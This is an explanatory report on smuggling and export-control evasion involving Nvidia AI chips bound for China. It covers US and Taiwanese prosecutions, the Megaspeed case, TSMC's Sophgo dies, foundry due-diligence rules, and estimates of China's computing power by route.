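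Exporting a chip without a required licence is illegal even if BIS would have granted one. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy some advanced chips. The same day, as The Wire China points out, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling ring, and many of the smuggled chips were the model that the government was now allowing. Those chips still needed a licence, which the smugglers did not have.

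Prosecutors usually add other charges to the export violation, which alone carries up to 20 years in prison. Smuggling carries up to 10 years, money laundering up to 20, and conspiring to defraud the United States up to 5. The counts against Hon Ning Ho, a defendant in Tampa, carry a combined maximum of 330 years, though judges rarely impose sentences close to such totals. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so prosecutors can bring charges even if the chips never arrive.

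Civil penalties can also be large. In July 2025 an American supplier of chip-design software agreed to pay a $95 million administrative penalty and forfeit $45 million over exports to a listed Chinese organisation. The settlement also covered criminal charges.

### Who has to check the buyer

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips to companies that build them into servers. Those companies sell the servers to data-centre operators, either directly or through distributors and resellers, and brokers may find the buyers. Many of these sales are not exports. A dealer in Alabama needs no licence to sell chips to a company in Florida, because the chips stay in the country, but the Florida company needs one to send them to China.

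Whoever exports the chips must obtain the licence, and by then the chips may have passed through several sales since leaving Nvidia. The companies with the most resources for checking customers often never deal with the final buyer, and the small reseller that does may be part of the smuggling scheme.

The ban on knowingly dealing in items involved in a violation also applies to sellers earlier in the supply chain. In the Tampa case, prosecutors charged Brian Raymond, the owner of an Alabama electronics company, with supplying chips for illegal export. Morrison Foerster finds that enforcement now also reaches freight forwarders, banks and data-centre operators. BIS expects sellers to check whether a customer has enough power, cooling and space for the chips it orders. A bank may notice that the company paying for the chips is not the one receiving them.

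How far Nvidia should check its customers' customers is disputed. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Nvidia said on 30 November that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and board.

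### The four stages of smuggling

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study by Harithas, divides smuggling into four stages: initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit, and transshipment. Smugglers first obtain the chips from a seller who would refuse a known Chinese buyer, then get them past customs and out of the port. Transshipment moves the chips through another country, so that the journey to China begins somewhere the original seller can't see.

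Harithas identifies 11 tactics across these stages and concludes that smuggling is probably more common than people suspect, partly because tactics work better in combination. Suppose, for example, that illegal shipments face three independent checks and each catches half of what reaches it. About 13 per cent of the shipments get through. If deception lowers each check's success rate to 20 per cent, 51 per cent get through, about four times as many, even though every check still catches some.

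### The main cases

Most of what the public knows about these schemes comes from prosecutors, and only a few defendants have admitted anything.

| Case | Sum or quantity | Route in the charges | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | About $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million of them allegedly diverted | US, Taiwan, South-East Asia, China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large, one more charged in December 2026 |
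| Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | US to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Both pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan, Houston | More than $30 million seized | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | Both pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
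| EarthMade, Los Angeles | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested, October 2026 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 of them allegedly sent to China | Taiwan to China | Nine people charged, August 2026 |

The sums are hard to compare. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, totals four of the American cases at about $974 million "in diverted chips and servers". But that total mixes payments received in the Tampa case with the value of goods in the others, and the Houston figure includes chips that never left the United States.

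EconoTimes reports that five American cases against 14 defendants had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence by the start of December 2026. It doesn't identify the case in which the evidence was excluded, or the evidence itself. Such a ruling doesn't decide guilt, but it stops prosecutors from using the material at trial. That could matter a great deal in a smuggling case, where proof of what the defendant knew may depend on a few messages or documents.

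### Front companies in Tampa and Houston

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an indictment alleging that Ho and Li used their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, to buy Nvidia chips for China, working with Raymond and Chen. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property transaction. Two shipments allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, involving 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

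The quantity is only 4% of the A100 cluster that High-Flyer built lawfully before the controls. The case is more useful for showing how little a buyer needed to resemble a chip customer. Morrison Foerster says that the defendants used fake contracts to make it appear that the chips were for users in Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say that the supplier was in on the scheme. If so, the seller's check on the buyer could not have worked.

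The first Houston case is better established because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in payments came from China. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice the gross gain.

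Dennis reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Dennis also quotes Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, who called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Checking whether the company could plausibly use or resell so many chips should have raised doubts before the sale.

### False labels and permitted destinations

The other Houston defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, deny the charges. The Justice Department attributes the $160 million to "Hsu and others", though news reports often link it to Gong and Yuan too. The three men's cases have separate docket numbers, and Covering Katy, a local news site, describes the charges against Gong and Yuan as concerning separate schemes.

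Prosecutors allege that buyers obtained chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in a warehouse then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped organise inspections of the chips and told the inspectors not to mention China. An undercover agent watched the relabelling in New Jersey on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, before it could reach China.

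In the ALX Solutions case, prosecutors likewise allege that the defendants misdeclared chips as items that normally need no licence. Freifeld reports for Reuters that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips and other technology from October 2022 to July 2025. Morrison Foerster adds that they formed the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. The export papers named freight forwarders, which normally only handle goods in transit, as the final users. ALX failed a BIS check on its declared users in Singapore.

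Greg Lui's company, EarthMade Computer, allegedly handled much larger quantities. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official saying that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers.

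Prosecutors say EarthMade submitted false documents naming permitted users and destinations. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork looked valid when the shipments left the United States, because exports to Malaysia and Singapore didn't require licences at the time. Officials therefore had no licence application to examine.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which has acknowledged that the case involves two of its employees and a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, directed a South-East Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and Ting-Wei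 "Willy" Sun acted as a broker and "fixer". A logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before sending them to China.

The Justice Department says the South-East Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Some news reports treat that full amount as the value of the diverted servers, but prosecutors say specifically that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If they are right, at least a fifth of the purchases, and possibly all of them, reached China.

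Super Micro's checks seem to have worked at first. Compliance staff responded to the buyer's growing orders by holding shipments and starting audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space. BIS recommends that sellers ask whether a customer has room for the servers, and the false leases would have made the buyer's answer convincing.

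In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The count is therefore not a measure of how many servers China received. Such a large stock should perhaps have worried the team anyway, since idle AI servers earn nothing and lose value as newer chips appear.

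The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), citing Reuters, dates the plea to 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) carried Reuters' report of the plea more than a month earlier. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence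 him on 8 September 2027.

The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts, but prosecutors must still prove their case against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, while Chang remains at large. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed a new indictment that adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, the Singapore computing company, and customers in China. The department also says one of the companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

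Super Micro says that the defendants deceived it and broke its policies. This account is consistent with the allegations about its compliance staff, although Fortune (2026) notes that the company had been in trouble over export controls before. Super Micro has cut ties with the three men named in the first indictment, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

### The Keelung indictment

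Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including Super Micro employees, on 24 August 2026. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

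EconoTimes reports that prosecutors allege 74 of the servers entered China. If each had the usual eight chips, that would be 592 chips. The other 56 servers were allegedly part of the scheme, but prosecutors do not count them among those that entered China.

The published accounts don't show which check failed. If the charges are true, the problem began inside the companies responsible for the checks. That would also fit the American allegations against Liaw and Chang. A seller's compliance department is a weaker safeguard when senior colleagues who stand to gain from sales work against it, and know-your-customer rules rely on sellers being willing to find out who their customers are.

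### A buyer outside China

Nearly all the cases involve a buyer or user outside China who could plausibly have wanted the chips. Until November 2026, naming a buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand usually meant that no official had to approve the sale. The real growth of data centres in the region also made large orders look normal. In the Houston relabelling case, some buyers allegedly claimed instead that the chips would stay in the United States.

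The same transit countries also recur across cases. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another alleged plan, in which three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company to ship to China through Thailand. These cases don't show that most chips passing through the transit countries are bound for China, and the pattern may partly reflect where American investigators look.

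Prosecutions are also a poor guide to the total amount of smuggling because investigators may not be able to pursue every case. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), unnamed insiders accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. No court has tested these accusations.

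After delivery, sellers and officials relied largely on paperwork and occasional visits to check that the chips were still where they should be. The visits could come late. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say $510 million of servers had gone to China by mid-May 2025. The company's audit followed in August. The Commerce Department's inspection came in December, seven months too late to stop those shipments even if the inspector had recognised the replicas at once.

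## Cases that fall between the categories

Megaspeed, the Singapore company named in the new Super Micro indictment, also rents out computing power, which was largely lawful until November 2026. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, chairman Tim Scott described companies using smuggling, "third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed's critics have linked it to all three practices, which the law treats differently.

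### Megaspeed: hosting abroad or diversion?

The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed split from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets by 2024, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry says Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and AI chips for data centres where it rents space (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

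How to classify this business before 19 November 2026 depends on two facts: where the chips ended up and who controlled the company.

| Where the chips went | Megaspeed's headquarters or ultimate parent | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in South-East Asia, rented to Chinese users | Outside China | Legal workaround |
| Stayed in South-East Asia | In China, with no licence for the purchase | Illicit evasion |
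| Sent on to China without a licence | Anywhere | Illicit evasion, by diversion |

Different chips could belong in different rows. The middle row is easy to overlook because a company with a Chinese parent could break the rule without sending any chips to China. BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The alias fits the reported history but doesn't show who owns Megaspeed now.

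Megaspeed denies any diversion. In December 2025 it said that BIS, the Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). The ministry has since said that it never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and it is working with Malaysian customs to find out whether the companies re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026).

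Both statements could be accurate, since an inspection that finds no problems doesn't prove there are none. A visit covers only the chips at one site on one day, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors replicas. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count that matched serial numbers against sales records would be much better evidence than the earlier visits, though Megaspeed is paying for the census.

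The case for diversion rests mainly on the indictment unsealed on 8 December. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers to China "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, allegedly told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed, some with Blackwell chips (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). At eight chips per server, that would be over 8,000 chips. Super Micro says it had blocked Megaspeed as a customer since February 2025 (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026), which would explain why anyone needed a front company.

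A manufacturer's block is company policy, though, not a licence requirement. If the servers had gone to a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, and Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, hiding its name from Super Micro would not by itself have violated a licence requirement. Naming a false user in the export papers would still have been a violation. The larger offence is the alleged shipment to China. A server can therefore be part of a legal workaround while it is in Malaysia and become a case of illicit evasion when someone ships it to China.

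Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, but they allege that Shao, the Chinese executive they added to the case, worked closely with a Megaspeed leader they call "Owner-1". A person familiar with the case told Reuters that Owner-1 is Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, who has not been charged either. If the allegation is true, Megaspeed will find it hard to argue that outsiders diverted the servers without its knowledge.

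### What Nvidia believed about Megaspeed

Nvidia's position depends on what it knew when it supplied the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and added that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A month earlier, the company had been less cautious, saying that the previous year's inquiry had "debunked" the claims. Under questioning, Huang said that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

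Even if its disbelief was sincere, a company that ignored warning signs can still have had "knowledge" under the EAR. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, one month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). Super Micro's block had come four months earlier. The most important question for Nvidia is therefore what its staff had seen before June, and nothing made public so far settles it.

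Prosecutors have not accused Jensen Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the alleged scheme.

Several inquiries into Megaspeed are still open. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, BIS agents checked its premises with Singaporean police in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Singapore is separately investigating suspected fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. House Democrats asked the Commerce Department to provide records by 1 December on whether anyone had halted its investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

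On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Exporting any item subject to the EAR to them now requires a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, so the listing is not evidence for either side. It cuts off Megaspeed's supply whichever row of the table applies.

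For now, the most plausible reading is that Megaspeed had a real hosting business and that some servers bought for it or its customers went to China. The claim about the servers depends on charges that prosecutors have yet to prove.

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei: a supplier that may not have known

Suppliers further up the chain can know even less about the final user. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which had said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. SMIC also made dies for this chip, so Huawei seemed to have a second source it wasn't supposed to have.

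Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design.

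If Huawei used Sophgo as a front, Huawei's part is illicit evasion, since TSMC would have needed a licence to make the dies for Huawei. TSMC's part is less clear, because the version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei applied only if the manufacturer knew that Huawei was involved. If TSMC did not know, it did not violate that rule by filling the order.

Heim argued that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, whether or not Huawei was involved. If the die exceeded the limits for advanced chips, sending it to China required a licence even if Sophgo had kept every one. TSMC would then have to argue that it was deceived about the chip as well as the customer. That defence would help less against civil penalties than in a criminal trial, because BIS can impose civil penalties without proving a wilful violation.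 Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, can be misled about a chip's performance. It receives the circuit layout and knows the die size, but it doesn't necessarily know what product the chip will go into or how fast the chip will run, which helps determine its TPP. Before 2025, it could largely rely on what the designer said unless something looked suspicious.

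### The foundry presumption

BIS reversed that position in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, belongs in class 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It then needs a licence wherever a 3A090.a chip would need one, unless it can overcome the presumption. The original rule offered three main ways to do so:

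- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or counts as authorised because it is based in a trusted country and meets BIS's conditions.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

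The foundry estimates the number of transistors from two things it already knows:

transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area

TSMC's 7-nanometre process is often quoted as fitting roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a 600-square-millimetre die counts as having 54 billion transistors, and the foundry would have to presume it was a restricted chip, whatever the designer said about its speed. Splitting the design into two 300-square-millimetre dies doesn't help, because the rule applies to the total across all the dies in the finished package.

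Under this rule, TSMC would probably have needed a licence for the Sophgo order even if nobody had discovered the link to Huawei. The technical measure in the earlier rules already covered the chip, and their scope already included Huawei. Their main flaw was the lack of a duty to check, which BIS then gave to the foundry, the company best placed to carry it out. A foundry that skips the check can no longer defend itself by saying that it believed its customer. If the packaging company lies about the transistor count, however, the case is still illicit evasion.

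The original presumption left room for smaller chips. A single 300-square-millimetre die at the same density counts as 27 billion transistors, so a Chinese designer could still order it if the packaging met the conditions. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster. The bureau says the change affects designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence.

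Those places now include Singapore and Malaysia, because BIS added them to the licence requirement in the same rule. A Chinese company that ordered chips through a Singapore designer would therefore face more scrutiny than before. The South China Morning Post reported in January 2025 that TSMC had cut ties with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, over a possible breach of the export controls.

### Data centres that served Chinese firms before November 2026

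TSMC had difficulty knowing the facts. For data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026, the law may be uncertain even if the facts are clear. BIS made claims about the legality of those arrangements in the introduction to its remote access rule, but Morrison Foerster calls the claims contestable.

BIS says that exporting advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China already required a licence. The word "for" could be read broadly. On that reading, whoever exported the chips that Indosat was installing in Jakarta for INF Tech needed a licence, even though Indosat owned them. The argument is much weaker when an operator buys chips for general use and rents some of them to a Chinese company a year later.

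The better arguments suggest that the rule changed the law. Statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2009 and 2014, which Wiley cites, had put rented computing outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The 90-day grace period for existing data centres would also be odd if the companies were already breaking the law. BIS describes the rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments, so the two can't have been fully aligned before.

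A court might also object to the timing. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if it would cause "unfair surprise" to regulated parties. An operator that relied on two published BIS positions could reasonably claim such surprise. Most ordinary rentals before 19 November 2026 therefore look like legal workarounds, while purchases made for one Chinese customer are more doubtful.

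That answer could change in particular cases, depending on what the parties knew. In May 2025 BIS warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that an overseas data centre would train AI models for Chinese customers and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A seller who knew this could break the rule by supplying the same servers that another seller supplied lawfully without knowing it.

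The dispute matters even for operators that have since stopped serving Chinese customers, because the US government generally has five years to bring a case. A rental from early 2025 could lead to one until early 2030. If BIS's view prevailed, banks and repair companies might also have to find out how a data centre acquired its chips before doing business with it, because they are banned from knowingly financing or servicing items involved in a violation.

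The new rule is clearer about later shipments. Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 2,000 H100s for a customer in Shenzhen. Their combined TPP is nearly 32 million, well over the threshold. If the operator has no Chinese parent and the purchase was lawful under the old rules, a shipment that arrived on 18 November 2026 was a legal workaround, but an identical shipment for the same buyer and customer that left the United States without a licence on 20 November was a violation.

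The change is more gradual for chips already in place. BIS threatens to cut off supply to operators that miss the February 2027 licence deadline, but it does not clearly say that continuing the service would be a violation. The threat means little to Megaspeed, which is already on the Entity List.

### Link speeds that could change after the sale

A chip's specification can be uncertain. The 2022 link-speed limit of 600 gigabytes a second also applied to chips "programmable" to reach it. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that Biren, a Shanghai chip designer, had changed the advertised speed of its BR100 from 640 gigabytes a second to 576. TSMC, which made Biren's chips, had already suspended supplies while it worked out whether the rule applied to them.

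The new speed on Biren's website was 4 per cent below the limit, but TSMC could not have told from that figure alone whether or how Biren had changed the chip. If Biren had permanently removed some of the link capacity, the chip was lawful and Biren had exploited a technical gap. If software could restore the old speed, the rule still covered the chip, and shipping it to China needed a licence. If Biren had changed only the website, the specification was false, and using it to avoid a licence was illicit evasion.

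How hard it is to restore the full speed of a chip slowed to meet export limits depends largely on how the manufacturer slowed it. Nvidia's A100 has 12 connections of 50 gigabytes a second each, for a total of 600, which is the export limit. Turning off four leaves 400, the speed of the A800. A manufacturer can disable a connection by burning out a tiny fuse on the chip, which is very hard to undo, or by changing a setting in the chip's control software, which may be easy to undo.

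A software lock that the manufacturer honestly expects to hold falls between these two. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit. Nothing similar is known to have happened with the A800. If it had, the A800 would arguably have been a restricted chip all along, because the 2022 wording applied to what the chip could be programmed to do, whatever its maker believed. Nvidia's honest mistake would have mattered for a criminal charge but not necessarily for a civil penalty.

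If a workshop in Shenzhen rewired a lawfully exported chip to make its links faster, the original sale would still have exploited a technical gap, because the chip met the limit when it was exported. But if the seller had planned the alteration with the buyer, the sale would look like a deliberate attempt to evade the licence requirement, and messages between the two companies would probably matter more than the chip's design.

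The same problem can arise with the limits on arithmetic. If Nvidia slowed the H20 partly by disabling working circuits, the chip is legal only while they stay disabled. Re-enabling enough of them to raise its arithmetic speed by just 2 per cent would take its TPP from 2,368 to above the 2,400 limit for chips of its density.

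## How much computing power each route supplies

Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. In peak computing speed, together they equal only about 224,000 H100s. Researchers compare routes in this unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents and a B200 as about 2.3.

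In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the fullest public count of China's computing power by route. It puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
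| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Mostly technical gap |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | Illicit evasion |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Mostly legal workaround |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Mostly domestic substitution |

Two rough checks support the overall total. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what China's AI models would need and also reached about 2.8 million. That analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million excluding rented chips.

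### Chips built to the limits

The sales figures for chips designed around the limits are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

| Chip | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Together these three Nvidia chips supplied about 378,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. Most of the other legal purchases were A100s that Chinese companies bought before the first controls. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 of AMD's MI308X as 21,500 H100-equivalents, which looks too high. At that rate, each chip would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 10,500, more than twice the level at which any data-centre chip needs a licence.

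H100-equivalents, which compare chips by arithmetic speed, badly understate the H20's capacity for inference. Much inference depends more on memory bandwidth, and by that measure 1.5 million H20s equal nearly 1.8 million H100s. Measuring by bandwidth adds little to the total for rented chips, because a B200 exceeds the H100 by about as much in bandwidth as in arithmetic speed. Technical gaps may therefore have supplied more inference capacity than any other route, while contributing relatively little to training.

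This supply has also largely stopped growing. The US government let H20 sales resume in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

In its April 2026 report, which is mainly about smuggling, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure averages two estimates, one based on the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and the other on the chips on sale inside China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so adding the estimates would count it twice.

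For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and news investigations. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that total.

The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, counting everything that the South-East Asian buyer ordered. The shipments to China that prosecutors specify make up only a fifth of that by value, or about 29,000. Prosecutors also allege that "most" of the servers went to China, so the true number is probably well above 29,000 if the charges are right.

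Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000. The Singapore company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and an Nvidia audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of them. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Without Megaspeed's missing chips, the documented total would be about 170,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

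Epoch AI next reduces the documented total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted computing power. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can also reveal earlier shipments.

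Suppose that 130,000 of the documented H100-equivalents really reached China, which is roughly what Epoch AI's central figures imply:

- If investigators found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000.
- If they found a tenth, it is 1.3 million.
- If they found 80 per cent, it is about 160,000.

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, running this kind of calculation many times with randomly chosen values for each uncertain input. The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from the detection rate, which is a judgement based on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, although neither involves moving servers across a border.

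The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to 146,000.

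For 2025, it uses a wider range for the number of sellers. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the H20 was banned and the Financial Times found a single seller that had sold almost $400 million of chips. The resale estimate for both years has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an even wider range, up to 2.3 million.

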